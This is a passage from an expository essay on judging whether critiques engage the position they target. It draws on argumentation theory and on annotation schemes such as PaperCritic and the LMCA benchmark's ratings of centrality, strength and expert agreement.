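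Jonathan Adler would relax the duty further and let arguers dismiss an objection without explanation if they have good reason to think it fails. Aikin replies by imagining a well-informed speaker who does this. The speaker's evidence supports the claim, but a hearer who can't see why the objection fails still has no good reason to accept the claim. The same distinction applies to a common complaint in reviews, "The authors do not discuss X". Readers who worry about X may remain unpersuaded, but the support for the conclusion suffers only if X would weaken it, and the critic should say how.

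Johnson's account of the duties of arguers also has a consequence for critics. If authors should answer known objections, a critic who raises one of those objections again should address the answer. Johnson's example of a dialectical tier comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. Mill argues that people who silence an opinion assume their own infallibility. He then considers the objection that a government assumes no more when it bans an error than when it does anything else on its own judgment. Mill answers that it assumes far more, because acting on an opinion that nobody has managed to refute is different from forbidding people to try to refute it. A critic would engage this answer by describing a case in which a government must forbid attempts to refute an opinion, but not by merely repeating that governments have to act on fallible judgment.

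Suppose the manager had given such an answer in the memo by writing, "The test questions came from the manual, and the manual's questions came from customers' calls." Critique A would still be true, but it would ignore that answer. To engage the memo, the critic would have to attack the answer, perhaps by pointing out that the company has changed its products since those calls.

Raters also need to notice how the author answered an objection. Aikin calls a reply *restoring* if it removes the objection, so that the original evidence supports the conclusion again, and *re-establishing* if it supplies new support. The sentence about customers' calls is a restoring reply. A manager who admitted that the manual's questions were untypical, but reported a live trial in which the assistant got 95% right, would be giving a re-establishing reply. The original test would then hardly matter, and even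 a sound criticism of it would target a claim the memo didn't need. The same criticism can therefore be central or peripheral, depending on what the author wrote later in the memo.

Govier rejects the idea that saying anything at all about an objection is enough to deal with it well. If authors list a weakness under "limitations" and then draw their conclusion as if it weren't there, a critic can fairly press the point, but should add that the authors raised it.

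### How much a critic should explain

Critics have a further responsibility when their objection is new to the author. *The burden of criticism* (van Laar and Krabbe, 2011) examines what critics owe when an author questions the criticism itself. Their answer depends largely on how *directive* the criticism is, meaning how far it shows the author what would satisfy the critic.

| Kind of criticism | Example from the memo | What the manager learns |
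|---|---|---|
| Pure challenge | Why think the test questions resemble customers' questions? | Claim 2 needs an argument of some kind |
| Bound challenge | Why think so? Couldn't they have come from the manual? | The manager must rule out the manual or show that it doesn't matter |
| Bare denial | They don't resemble customers' questions. | The critic rejects claim 2 |
| Denial with a counterargument | They don't, because they came from the manual. | The manager must refute this reason or disarm it |
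| Argued challenge to something everyone took for granted | We have always trusted the test team's count of correct answers, but last month's audit found errors in it. | The manager must deal with the audit |

A critique can be directive without engaging the claim. Given "Ask thirty more staff and I'll be satisfied", the manager knows exactly what to do, but the request concerns the survey, on which very little depends. D does poorly on both directiveness and engagement.

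Van Laar and Krabbe hold that whether a critic may express doubt without explaining it depends on the claim's prior status. If the critic never accepted the claim, or accepted it only for the moment, "Why?" is a legitimate move. The arguer may ask for the reasons behind the doubt, and the critic may decline to give them, although explaining is better because it helps settle the disagreement. A critic who challenges a *presumption*, which the parties took for granted when they began, must on request explain the doubt and justify reopening the matter. Van Laar and Krabbe call refusing to explain the "Fallacy of Thwarting". Only critics who deny a claim, rather than just doubt it, must argue for the denial if the arguer asks.

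In their example, Bruce says that a test tube contains no living organism because it contains no phosphorus. Wilma may ask whether he is sure about the phosphorus without giving a reason. If she questions whether life needs phosphorus, she is challenging a presumption of biology, so she owes Bruce an explanation, such as that arsenic might serve the same function, and a reason for thinking that biologists should now reconsider the presumption. In the memo, a critic may question the source of the test questions without giving a reason, but should have a reason for asking whether the manager invented the 480.

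In a commentary published with van Laar and Krabbe's paper, Marcelo Dascal objects that these duties can't hold in every kind of debate. In a dispute that each side wants to win, a critic who tells the opponent how to reply works against their own goal. He is right about such disputes, but a review is supposed to help somebody decide about a piece of work or improve it. Reviewers also often get only one turn, so they should explain their doubts without waiting for the author to ask.

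Explaining a criticism in more detail isn't always better, because a specific demand carries its own assumptions. *Criticism in Need of Clarification* (van Laar, 2014) discusses a critic who says "Why? Says who?" without indicating whether the opinion of an expert, a witness or the public would do. Macagno (2013), in a commentary on the conference version of that paper, describes the critic's choice. A plain "Why?" commits the critic to very little but lets the arguer answer in almost any way. "Is there an expert who says so?" narrows the acceptable answers, but the arguer can fairly ask why an expert's word should be better than other reasons. Likewise, a reviewer who writes "The authors must compare their method with method M" makes a clear request but owes the authors a reason why their conclusion needs that comparison.

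Macagno also treats a question about a particular expert differently from a question about expertise in general. If a critic asks whether Silva is a good expert, the manager has to back up the choice, although under Carneades the critic would have to support some doubts of this kind. But a critic who asks why anyone should believe experts is attacking a rule the discussion had taken for granted, and has to give grounds for abandoning it.

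Johnson draws a related distinction between an objection, which presents a difficulty for an argument, and a criticism, which asserts that the argument has a defect and supports that assertion. This is a narrower use of "criticism" than most people's, and he thinks arguers should give criticisms priority. Van Laar (2016), in *Commentary on Ralph H. Johnson's "On Distinguishing Between an Objection and a Criticism"*, doubts that the ranking is justified. One of Johnson's examples of an objection is "But how do you distinguish between X and Y?" Van Laar points out that this also contains reasoning, since the critic doubts the position because, for all the arguer has shown, it can't separate X from Y. The reasoning explains the doubt without trying to prove the position wrong. An author may learn as much from it as from a full counterargument, so a score that rewards critics just for asserting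 more would be a poor guide to which critiques deserve an answer.

### Doubts that a critic cannot yet support

A critic may have a good doubt before anyone has the evidence to back it. Walton discusses the Getty kouros, a marble statue of a young man that the J. Paul Getty Museum bought in 1985. The geologist Stanley Margolis found that magnesium had leached out of its surface. He concluded that this could happen only over many centuries, so no forger could have made the statue. In the 1990s the marine chemist Miriam Kastner produced the same kind of change in a laboratory. Her result removed Margolis's reason for ruling out a forger, though it didn't show that the statue was a fake. The museum labels the statue "Greek, about 530 BC, or modern forgery".

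Before Kastner's experiment, a critic could have asked whether a forger might have treated the stone chemically. The question would have challenged the same claim her result did, the one Margolis's argument depended on, but with much less evidence. A rule that every criticism must come with checkable evidence, like the one in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, would have excluded it. Without any such rule, a critic could overwhelm Margolis with questions about every step of his work, and a language model could do so with almost no effort.

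A bound challenge is a reasonable compromise. The critic identifies the claim and a specific way it might be wrong, and asserts only that the author hasn't excluded it. Margolis would have known what he needed to test if a critic had asked, "Could a forger have leached out the magnesium with chemicals?" A critic who asks this should have some reason to think it is chemically possible, but needn't have done the experiment.

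## Criteria for judging engagement

An annotator with hundreds of criticisms to judge needs short questions rather than theories. The theories of criticism suggest five, which the annotator should ask about one criticism at a time, in this order:

1. *Target*: does the position make or need the claim that the critic attacks?
2. *Loss*: how much support would the conclusion lose if that claim failed?
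3. *Specificity*: does the critic give a reason that applies to this position in particular?
4. *Answers*: does the critic take up any answer that the position already gives?
5. *Settlement*: does the critic show what would settle the matter?

Target comes first because a criticism that misses the position has no loss to measure. Whether the criticism is true needs a separate judgement.

### The five tests

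The target test draws on the idea of focus and the rule against straw men. A criticism passes if the annotator can quote the claim it disputes or, if the claim is unstated, write it in the weakest form the argument needs. Small differences in wording decide borderline cases. Cooper and colleagues discuss an argument that the ability to remember everything makes AI agents potentially very dangerous. A critic replies by describing an agent that remembers a lot and is fairly harmless. The example refutes the claim that such a memory always makes an agent dangerous, but the author wrote only "potentially", so the criticism fails.

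The loss test comes from the distinction between linked and convergent premises. The annotator supposes that the attacked claim is false, whatever the critic has shown, and passes the criticism if the conclusion would then lose much of its support. The rare type of question missing from the manager's test is a hard case, because the conclusion depends on claim 2 but this exception to the claim barely matters. *PaperCritic* (Ryu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) handles such cases with two scores. *Claim linkage* is how directly a criticism targets one of a paper's main claims, and *severity* is how much the criticism would damage that claim if it were sound. A criticism about the missing question type would score high on linkage and low on severity.

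Specificity draws on van Laar and Krabbe's point that some criticisms convey the critic's reasons and others hardly hint at them. A simple check is to move the criticism to a review of some other memo. If it still fits unchanged, as D would, it fails. F is borderline because it would fit any memo that proposes using something that makes mistakes. It names a particular drawback, which is more specific than "this could have downsides", but not whom it would affect or how large it might be. It would pass easily if it added that a wrong answer could make customers miss a refund deadline. Length is a poor guide to specificity. Ryu and colleagues tell the model that compares criticisms that a long one covering many possible causes can be less specific than a short one identifying a single equation or comparison.

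The answers test applies Johnson's dialectical tier to the critic. A criticism passes if the position contains no answer to it, or if the critic says what is wrong with the answer. *ReviewScore* (2025) uses a similar idea when it defines a review point as "misinformed" if it asks a question that the paper already answers or relies on incorrect premises about the paper. Under its rules, "This is never explained" is false whenever the paper gives an explanation, however brief or unconvincing. That is strict, but a critic who had read the explanation could have attacked it.

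Answers that the author only implies are harder to judge. Cooper and colleagues call a point "priced in" if anyone who would write the position must already know it. One of their positions proposes that the state make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, relocating households if necessary. A critic objects that people have a right to choose where they live. The raters discussed how far the author had already allowed for this objection and still disagreed widely. It seems safer to fail a criticism as priced in only when the text shows that the author knew the point, as the manager's report of 480 correct answers out of 500 does with C.

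The settlement test is about how directive a criticism is, in van Laar and Krabbe's term. A criticism passes if the author can tell what finding, correction or argument would answer it. In philosophy the answer will rarely be a finding. One position in Cooper and colleagues' dataset is that lack of money doesn't reduce a person's freedom, because only interference by others can. The critic compares somebody born without legs with somebody whose government removed their legs at birth, and finds it odd to call only the second unfree to walk. No experiment could settle this, but the criticism passes because the author knows to supply a reason for treating the two people differently. A criticism can fail this test and still engage the position, as a bare "Why?" about claim 2 does.

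| Criticism | Target | Loss | Specificity | Answers | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Questions came from the manual | Claim 2 | Most of the case | Yes | None to take up | Compare them with customers' questions |
| B: Only 12 staff asked | Claim 4 | Very little | Yes | None to take up | Ask more staff |
| C: Assistant does err | No such claim | Nothing | No | Ignores the 20 reported errors | Reread the memo |
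| D: Be more thorough | Unclear | Impossible to tell | No | None to take up | Never says how much is enough |
| E: 480 of 500 is not 96% | Step from claim 1 to claim 3 | Most of the case | Yes | None to take up | Do the division |
| F: Cost of wrong answers | Unstated premise of the last step | Most of the case | Partly | None to take up | Estimate the cost |

E passes every test even though it is false, which is the right result for a measure of engagement. B fails only the loss test, so an annotator who skipped that question would rate B the same as A. Because D is vague, it fails on target and loss as well as specificity.

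### Schemes for rating arguments

Researchers already had a detailed scheme for rating arguments, and a critique is itself an argument. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, surveyed the theories and arranged 15 dimensions of quality in a taxonomy. Below overall quality are three broad dimensions. *Cogency* is logical quality, *effectiveness* is success in persuading the audience, and *reasonableness* is how well the argument helps to resolve the issue. Eleven narrower dimensions make up the rest, and four of them come close to engagement:

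| Dimension | Definition | Nearest test |
|---|---|---|
| Local relevance | A premise contributes to accepting or rejecting the argument's own conclusion | None |
| Local sufficiency | The premises together make it rational to draw that conclusion | None |
| Global relevance | The argument helps people reach a conclusion on the issue | Target, loosely |
| Global sufficiency | The argument rebuts the counterarguments that its author could anticipate | Answers |

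The two local dimensions concern how a text's premises relate to its own conclusion, so a straw man can score well on both. Suppose C's author had written, "The assistant got 20 questions wrong, so it is not true that it never errs." The premise is true, relevant and sufficient. An annotator who rated that sentence alone would call it cogent and have no reason to check it against the memo.

Global relevance is a better criterion, but it ties the critique to an issue rather than to a position. Cooper and colleagues imagine a position that claims only that one voting system, the single transferable vote, resists tactical voting better than first-past-the-post. A critic answers that the single transferable vote tends to elect extreme candidates. This answer has global relevance because it would help people choose a voting system, but it disputes nothing in the position. *Are Large Language Models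 Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024) simplifies the definition to relevance for resolving a discussion around the conclusion's topic, so even more critiques qualify.

Global sufficiency matches the answers test if the annotator counts the position's own replies among the objections that a critic should anticipate. Global sufficiency was hard to use in practice. Three annotators rated 304 short arguments from debate websites, and a majority gave the top score for global sufficiency to only one argument. Even the two annotators who agreed most reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.27, compared with 0.47 for local relevance.

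The taxonomy may be more useful for describing what a critic alleges about the position. In A, the critic alleges that a premise isn't acceptable, and in F, that the premises aren't sufficient. The taxonomy has good names for these faults, but someone still has to judge how much each would weaken the memo.

Wachsmuth and colleagues' results also give reason not to rely on broad questions. Ratings of cogency, which is supposed to measure logic, and effectiveness, which is supposed to measure persuasion, had a correlation of 0.81. This may be because good arguments persuade people, or because the annotators let one general impression decide both scores. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) used the same taxonomy in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, where models chose the better of two arguments on logical, rhetorical or dialectical grounds. The two arguments share a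 topic, but neither has to be a response to the other, so a model could match the human choices perfectly without judging engagement.

### Schemes for rating peer reviews

Instruments for rating peer reviews at least assume that there is a paper under review. According to Yang, Thelwall and He (2026) in *Beyond Human-Likeness*, they cover whether the reviewer discusses the importance and originality of the research, its methods, its presentation and the interpretation of its results, and whether the comments are constructive and backed by reasons. Editors have good reason to want all of this. But a reviewer of the memo could satisfy the item on methods without addressing the accuracy estimate, by raising B, supporting the comment with the headcount and suggesting a larger survey.

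Yang and colleagues' own experiment shows that criticisms can become better argued with little change in what they target. They had a language model review 600 conference papers, once with ordinary instructions and once with instructions to think like an expert about importance, evidence and alternative explanations. They scored the argumentative structure of each criticism from 1 to 5, with 1 for a bare claim and more for data, reasoning, backing or a rebuttal. The expert instructions raised the average from 1.77 to 2.96, while human reviewers averaged 1.58. But the share of criticisms aimed at a paper's concepts, framing or limitations, rather than its facts and procedures, rose only from 38% to 41%, compared with 45% for humans. A model assigned these labels, and it agreed rather poorly with a human auditor about which criticisms contained reasoning (kappa 0.31), so the exact scores are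 not very reliable. The share of conceptual criticisms also does not measure engagement, since a complaint about procedure, such as A, can be among the most damaging things anyone could say about the memo.

PaperCritic's scheme is the closest to the five tests. Ryu and colleagues derived it from interviews with seven AI researchers, who had rated criticisms of papers and explained their ratings. A criticism counts as high-quality if its factual premises are correct and it scores at least 2 out of 3 on both linkage and severity. When a model applied this scheme to about 23,000 human and AI criticisms, it rated 28% as correct but not substantive and 27% as both. A score for correctness alone would not have distinguished these two groups.

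Three PhD students also scored 226 of the criticisms. The average correlation between pairs of students was 0.64 for correctness, 0.61 for linkage and lowest, at 0.56, for severity, the counterpart of the loss test. People can evidently apply such questions with some consistency, though a correlation doesn't show whether one rater is harsher than another. The scheme has no separate score for settlement, and it excludes criticisms that cite outside work, so it would leave out a criticism that pointed to a published trial of the same assistant.

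### One criticism or the whole critique

The tests apply to single criticisms, so an annotator must first divide each critique, and the division can change the result. Suppose a review contains A, B and D, and only A engages the memo. If the annotator splits A into a remark about the manual, a remark about its wording and a request for customers' own questions, the share of criticisms that engage the memo rises from one in three to three in five, although the review is the same. To guard against this, Ryu and colleagues keep a claim together with its explanation and any request that follows from it, and separate two claims only when the reasons behind them differ.

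Averaging scores over individual criticisms also rewards caution, because a model can score higher while finding fewer problems. Ryu and colleagues trained a reviewer model with a reward based on both the share of its criticisms that were high-quality and its coverage of known problems. When they removed coverage from the reward, the share of high-quality criticisms rose from 47% to 65%, but coverage fell from 51% to 10%.

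Scoring the whole critique at once avoids both problems. Cooper and colleagues' raters do this and consider the attacked claims in combination, which matters when the reasons are convergent. But the author can't tell from a single number which paragraph to read.

The two groups also treat mistakes differently. Under Ryu and colleagues' rules, a criticism fails if one premise that matters to it is false, even if the rest is valid. Cooper and colleagues' raters count failed arguments against a critique's correctness, but not against their estimate of how far it refutes the position. The strict rule suits a reader who has to trust every line. The lenient rule is better for measuring engagement, since A would still be aimed at claim 2 if it also contained a false remark about the manual's age. A sensible compromise is to apply the five tests to each criticism and then ask the loss question once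 more, about all the attacked claims together.

### Omissions

Some of the most serious criticisms concern something the author left out, so there is no sentence to mark. Van Laar counts a challenge to repair an "alleged flaw or omission" as a critical reaction like any other, but omissions are harder to fit into an annotation scheme. One option is to set them aside, as Ou and colleagues do, but that could exclude F. Another is to use a general label for missing material, but that would put F in the same category as a complaint about a missing page number.

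Ryu and colleagues link the missing item to the claim it would support. If a reviewer asks for an extra comparison, the annotating model looks for the claim the reviewer wants it to test, and the request can earn a high linkage score if that claim needs the comparison. This is the best of the three options, and an annotator can apply it by completing the sentence "Without X, the author can't support Y." For F, X is an estimate of what wrong answers cost, and Y is claim 5. For D, nobody can fill in X. A complaint that the memo ignores rival products is borderline. The manager needs that comparison if the memo recommends this assistant over the others, but hardly needs it if the company has already ruled them out.

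Checking that something is missing takes more work than checking a quotation, because the annotator has to search the whole text, including any appendix. The check also proves little, because every paper lacks countless experiments and a critic who lists some will nearly always be right that they are missing. Annotators should therefore judge criticisms of omissions almost entirely by the loss test.

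That test should ignore how easily the author could fill the gap. Ryu and colleagues give low severity to evidence gaps that more support could probably close. This is reasonable for a conference that expects revisions, but it mixes the difficulty of filling a gap with the need to fill it. An afternoon with the finance department might be enough to get the estimate requested in F, but until the manager has it, the case for deployment still depends on an assumption that nobody has checked.

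## Experts' ratings of centrality and strength

An annotator can answer the loss test with a number instead of a yes or no. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues collected such numbers in LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), the dataset behind their examples about voting systems, freedom and housing. LMCA covers *conceptual* questions, which have no answer that anyone can realistically check and no agreed method for finding one. These include most philosophical questions and many in decision theory and AI safety. The team assumes that experts who can't settle such a question can still judge a particular argument about it fairly reliably if they see the argument in context.

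Each entry consists of a position, a critique that tries to refute it, and at least one expert's rating of the critique. Positions range from a single line to many pages. The team adapted 24 of them from transcripts of competitive debates and generated a few entries from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Some LSAT questions ask which fact, if true, would refute an argument, which is nearly a yes-or-no version of centrality. People wrote some of the critiques and language models wrote others.

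The first version of the dataset had 951 critiques of 442 positions, with 1,458 ratings by six people. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) gives the totals as of August 2026 as 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings. Each rating took at least several minutes and sometimes more than half an hour. Even at five minutes each, 2,140 ratings would take almost 180 hours.

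Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

| Dimension | Meaning of a score of 1 |
|---|---|
| Centrality | The position collapses if the attacked claims are false |
| Strength | The critique completely refutes the claims it attacks |
| Correctness | Every statement in the critique is true |
| Clarity | A reader who makes an effort can tell what the critic means |
| Dead weight | Nothing in the critique contributes to an argument |
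| Single issue | The critique makes only one independent point |
| Overall | The critique refutes the position and is otherwise well made |

### Centrality as a share of the position

To rate centrality, the rater applies the loss test to all the attacked claims together and estimates how much of the position would be lost if they were false. "X may not be true" and "X is false" get the same centrality rating because both attack X.

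If the position is a bare statement, a centrality of $p$ means that someone who fully believed the statement would now believe it with confidence $1-p$. If the position is an argument, $p$ is the share of the argument's effect on the reader's confidence that would disappear.

The rubric includes a case with two independent reasons. Claims X and Y each have a 50% chance of being true, and either would be enough to establish Z. The chance that at least one is true is $1 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$. If X turns out to be false, only Y is left, and the chance of Z drops to 50%. The centrality of an attack on X is therefore

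$$c = \frac{0.75 - 0.50}{0.75} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

This assumes that Z can't be true unless X or Y is. Suppose a reader would still give Z a 20% chance without either reason. The full argument then raises the reader's confidence from 20% to 80%, a gain of 60 points. Without X, the argument raises it only to 60%, a gain of 40 points, so the loss is again a third. A rater who compared 80% with 60% would get a quarter, so it matters that raters judge an argument by how much it changes the reader's confidence, not by the final confidence.

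An attack on both X and Y has a centrality of 1. Centrality also depends on the author's emphasis. If the author treats Y as certain and mentions X only as a hedge, an attack on X has a centrality close to 0.

The same calculation works for the memo. The invented strengths of 0.8 for the accuracy estimate and 0.3 for the staff's opinion gave a combined support of 0.86. Critique A would remove the accuracy estimate and leave a support of 0.30, so its centrality is 0.56/0.86, or about 0.65. Critique B would remove the staff's opinion and leave 0.80, so its centrality is about 0.07. Critique E is false, but it has the same centrality as A because it disputes the arithmetic behind the accuracy estimate.

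Centrality is less helpful when a critic attacks only the conclusion. Such critiques normally get a 1, unless they concern a minor part of the conclusion or an unimportant special case. The critic who opposed deployment because a regulator was about to ban such systems would therefore get the maximum centrality score without discussing any of the manager's reasons. That score is a fair estimate of what is at stake, but it doesn't show whether the critic read anything besides the conclusion.

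### Strength and the product

Strength is the share of the attacked claims that the critique refutes. If a critique halves a reader's confidence in a claim they had found convincing, its strength is 0.5. Raters judge how good the critic's reasons are, not how confidently the critic presents them.

Multiplying centrality $c$ by strength $s$ gives the degree to which the critique refutes the whole position:

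$$r = c \times s.$$

In the X and Y example, suppose a critic halves the chance of X, from 50% to 25%. The chance of Z falls from 75% to 62.5%, a loss of one sixth, which is exactly the centrality of X (1/3) times the strength of the critique (1/2). The product is only approximate when a critic attacks several claims. If the critic halves the chances of both X and Y, the chance of Z falls to about 44%, a loss of 42%. Multiplying their joint centrality of 1 by a strength of 0.5 would give a loss of 50%.

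Raters also have to score critiques that succeed against one claim and fail against another. Suppose one critique attacks only X and refutes it, so its centrality is 1/3 and its strength is 1. Another refutes X in the same way but adds a hopeless attack on Y. Its centrality is 1 because it attacks both claims, so the rater gives it a strength of only 1/3. The product is 1/3 for both critiques, as it should be, since they do the same damage.

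Bad arguments therefore don't lower a critic's score on the product unless they change the meaning of the good ones. This rule is generous to language models, which can easily produce long lists of objections. Wrong arguments do lower the score for correctness and usually the score for single issue.

They can also lower the overall score, which is the product adjusted for insight, clarity, errors and padding. Good writing and insight might raise a critique from 0.5 to 0.6, while a perfect refutation that is confusing and full of mistakes might get only 0.5.

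Raters somewhat reduce a critique's strength if a small, obvious change to the position would answer it. They make an exception for proposed methods and experiments. A critique that identifies a loophole in an AI safety technique can still score highly, even if the loophole is easy to close. The exception is sensible because people might use the technique before anyone closes the loophole.

### Straw men, generic complaints and padding

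A critique can miss a position in several ways, which the rubric scores on different dimensions. A straw man gets a low centrality score. The critic of the AI-memory argument showed that a perfect memory doesn't always make an agent dangerous, but the author had only called it potentially dangerous. Raters judge strength against the claim the critic attacked, so this critique could get a fairly high strength of, say, 0.8. With a centrality of 0.05, the product would be 0.04. The straw man wouldn't have reduced centrality if the critic had gone on to attack something the author did write.

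Generic complaints get strength ratings of about zero. In a long text, saying which claim lacks support can raise the rating a little, but not much unless the claim is doubtful on its face. Bare disagreement also rates poorly. If an author writes that only 10% of people have some property, "which isn't many", a critic has to explain why 10% is a lot in that context, not just say that it is.

Appeals to authority also get no credit for strength. For example, "most philosophers reject dualism" gets a zero as a critique of a position that defends dualism, the view that the mind isn't physical. Walton's scheme for expert opinion would give that remark some provisional weight. The stricter rule makes sense for a dataset about questions where the experts' conclusions are disputed, though it would be a poor rule for a medical paper.

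*Dead weight* is material that does not argue, clarify or inform. In one of the rubric's examples, a critic complains that a position ignores "nuanced complexities" without saying which ones or why they matter. Another example concerns deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training while hiding other aims. A critic argues that this is implausible, then adds that the real problems with AI are bias and poor generalisation. The addition is dead weight unless the position ranked deceptive alignment above other problems.

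To decide whether a point is dead weight, raters consider whether a reasonable person could think it counts against the position, and whether the critic seems to think so. Irrelevant arguments therefore aren't always dead weight, and a fallacy is rated as a bad argument instead. Long-windedness alone isn't dead weight either. Remarks about tone usually are, but "the author offers only emotional language in place of a reason for X" is not, because it backs up the complaint that X is unsupported.

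### Why the team uses only the product

Raters often can't tell whether a critique is central but weak or peripheral but strong, because critics rarely state exactly what they are attacking. The team illustrates this with approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like. Suppose a critic argues that approval voting is bad because it violates an extremely important criterion. Suppose also that it does violate the criterion, but the criterion isn't important.

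One rater may think the critic is attacking the claim that approval voting meets every important criterion. That claim is central, but the critic hasn't refuted it. Another may think the critic is attacking the claim that approval voting meets this particular criterion. The critic has refuted that claim, but it hardly matters. The first rater might give 0.9 for centrality and 0.1 for strength, and the second 0.1 for centrality and 0.9 for strength, so both products are 0.09.

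The same thing happens with real critiques. For one about approval voting, raters gave centralities from 0.33 to 0.5 and strengths from 0.55 to 0.94. Each rater's product of centrality and strength therefore lies between 0.18 and 0.47. That range is still wide, so using the product removes only the disagreement that comes from dividing credit differently between the two ratings.

The team found this ambiguity so common that the raters don't try to resolve disagreements about centrality or strength alone, or score models on either one alone. They keep the two ratings because the division is clear for some critiques and helps them think about a critique and understand one another's scores.

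Using the product of centrality and strength is reasonable for measuring how good a critique is, but it is a problem for measuring engagement, which is much closer to centrality. A critique that attacks the right claim and fails (centrality 1, strength 0.1) has the same product, 0.1, as a successful nitpick (centrality 0.1, strength 1).

The product still gives some information about engagement. Since strength can't exceed 1, centrality must be at least as large as the product, so a product of 0.7 guarantees a centrality of at least 0.7. A high product is good evidence of engagement, but a low one can occur with either low or high centrality. The average overall score in the first version was a little above 0.3, so many critiques fall in the range where the product is least informative.

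### Measuring the distance between two raters

Mean squared error, the usual way to compare two sets of ratings, works badly here because it rewards hedging. Suppose every critique deserves either 0 or 1 and a judge picks the right one 80% of the time. If the judge gives 0s and 1s, the mean squared error is 0.20. If the same judge gives 0.2s and 0.8s, it falls to 0.16, although the judge understands the critiques no better. A judge can also lower its error by knowing that most critiques in the dataset are poor, without understanding any of them.

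The team therefore uses the *weighted pairwise ranking error*, which checks whether a judge puts two critiques of the same position in the same order as the expert. If the order is wrong, the error is the difference between the expert's two overall scores, and a tie counts as half that difference. For example, reversing critiques the expert scored 0.45 and 0.43 gives an error of 0.02, while reversing critiques scored 0.9 and 0.1 gives an error of 0.8. The team averages these errors within each position and then across positions. Random ratings had an average error of 0.173.

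Ranking ignores absolute quality, which matters to someone who wants to know whether a critique is any good and not just whether it beats another. For this purpose the team combines the differences on all the dimensions. Writing $\Delta$ for the absolute difference between two raters' scores, the distance is

$$0.5\,\Delta_{\text{overall}} + 0.2\,\Delta_{cs} + 0.1\,\Delta_{\text{clarity}} + 0.1\,\Delta_{\text{correctness}} + 0.05\,\Delta_{\text{dead weight}} + 0.05\,\Delta_{\text{single issue}},$$

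where $\Delta_{cs}$ is the difference between the two products. If the expert gave the critique less than 0.5 for clarity, only the overall score and clarity count, with equal weight, because the other ratings of an unintelligible text mean very little.

For example, Cooper's scores for the critique about legs and freedom were 0.35 overall, 0.30 for the product and 0.34 for correctness, while Alex Kastner's were 0.70, 0.70 and 0.90. They agreed on everything else. The distance between their ratings is 0.175 + 0.08 + 0.056, or about 0.31, and more than half of it comes from the overall score.

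The benchmark has since switched to a simpler score. According to Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks progress in AI, the current LMCA score is 100 times the Pearson correlation between a model's overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings. Correlation is unaffected by whether a judge is generally harsh or lenient, which removes part of the problem with squared error. But centrality now affects the score only through the overall rating.

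Cooper and colleagues estimate from the experts' disagreements that even a perfect judge would score only about 85, because it could not predict the noise in human ratings. This score corresponds to a correlation of 0.85, so the judge's ratings would account for about 72% of the variation in the experts' ratings.

### How far the experts agreed

To test how well raters agreed, six people rated critiques from a shared set of 52, which covered 19 positions. Cooper, Oesterheld, Kastner and Chi Nguyen rated all of them, Lukas Gloor rated 43 and Lukas Finnveden rated 23. At first, nobody saw anyone else's ratings. Cooper didn't know which critiques were in the test, though the others usually did.

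They then discussed and revised the ratings, spending 7 to 8 hours in two meetings and more time in writing. They had agreed to change a rating only because of an argument about the critique, not just because others disagreed. The table gives each rater's average distance from the group's final average, as a range from the closest rater to the furthest.

| | First ratings | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
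| Critiques that everyone rated | 0.064 to 0.149 | 0.044 to 0.065 |
| All 52 critiques | 0.081 to 0.127 | 0.058 to 0.069 |

Each rater's own scores are included in the average, which makes agreement look stronger in the final figures. With four raters, someone who is 0.08 from the mean of the other three is only 0.06 from the mean of all four.

People who talk for eight hours may also converge for reasons that have little to do with the critiques. Cooper's ratings offer a partial check on this. She went back over most of them before any discussion, and her distance from the final average dropped from 0.123 to 0.077. She could consult model judges' ratings as she did this, but felt that they added very little to the rereading. Much of her improvement therefore came from rereading rather than from the meetings.

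Most of the dataset never went through this process, so the first ratings better indicate its reliability. Larger comparisons show similar or slightly lower agreement. Oesterheld's average distance from Cooper's first ratings was 0.139 on 209 critiques, Nguyen's was 0.151 on 103, and Kastner's was 0.159 on 127. Models had begun to approach this level of agreement by 2025.

The experts agreed much more on how to rank the critiques than on what scores to give them. Measured against the final averages, their first ratings had ranking errors between 0.007 and 0.024, far below the 0.173 for random ratings on the wider dataset. The test is too small for these figures to be precise, but they suggest that experts can usually tell which of two critiques is better even when they disagree about how good each one is.

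### The disputes that remained

Discussion brought nearly all the large disagreements down to a gap of at most 0.3 between any two raters. In one case, raters with opposite views on whether a critique's conclusion was true still largely agreed about its strength, as the team had hoped. Three disagreements stayed large, including one in which the raters still found each other's readings of the text implausible.

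The other two concerned the critique about legs and freedom, and the objection that people have a right to choose where they live. All four raters gave both critiques a centrality of 1, so the product of centrality and strength for each is equal to its strength.

| Rater | Freedom: product | Freedom: overall | Housing: product | Housing: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
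| Kastner | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Nguyen | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Oesterheld | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The overall scores are within 0.07 of the products, as expected if raters start from the product. Oesterheld rated one critique more generously than any other rater did and the other more harshly, so correcting for each person's general severity wouldn't remove these disagreements.

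Nobody disagreed about centrality, which matters more for engagement. The freedom dispute was about how compelling the comparison between the two people without legs is, and the housing dispute was about how far the author had already allowed for the objection. These disagreements affected the ratings of strength and, for the freedom critique, correctness. Two examples can't establish a rule, especially since the team chose them to illustrate disagreement, but they show that experts can agree completely about what a critique attacks while disagreeing widely about whether it succeeds.

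### Why experts read the same critique differently

Raters had more trouble with interpreting the texts than with philosophical disagreement. One position is a blog post by Oesterheld about self-locating beliefs, which are beliefs about who or where in the world one is. Raters debated whether the post's main conclusion was that these beliefs still matter to people with a pragmatist outlook, or whether that was one conclusion among several. One critique attacked a pragmatist axiom near the start of the post, and the critique's centrality depended on which reading was right. The raters couldn't agree even though one of them had written the post, so annotators of longer papers should probably write down the conclusion before they rate anything.

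Under the rubric, raters read an ambiguous position fairly literally and give most weight to the plausible reading on which the critique does worst. A critique that refutes only one of two equally plausible readings should get a very low score. A critic can avoid this by addressing both readings, as Olga did with "sports".

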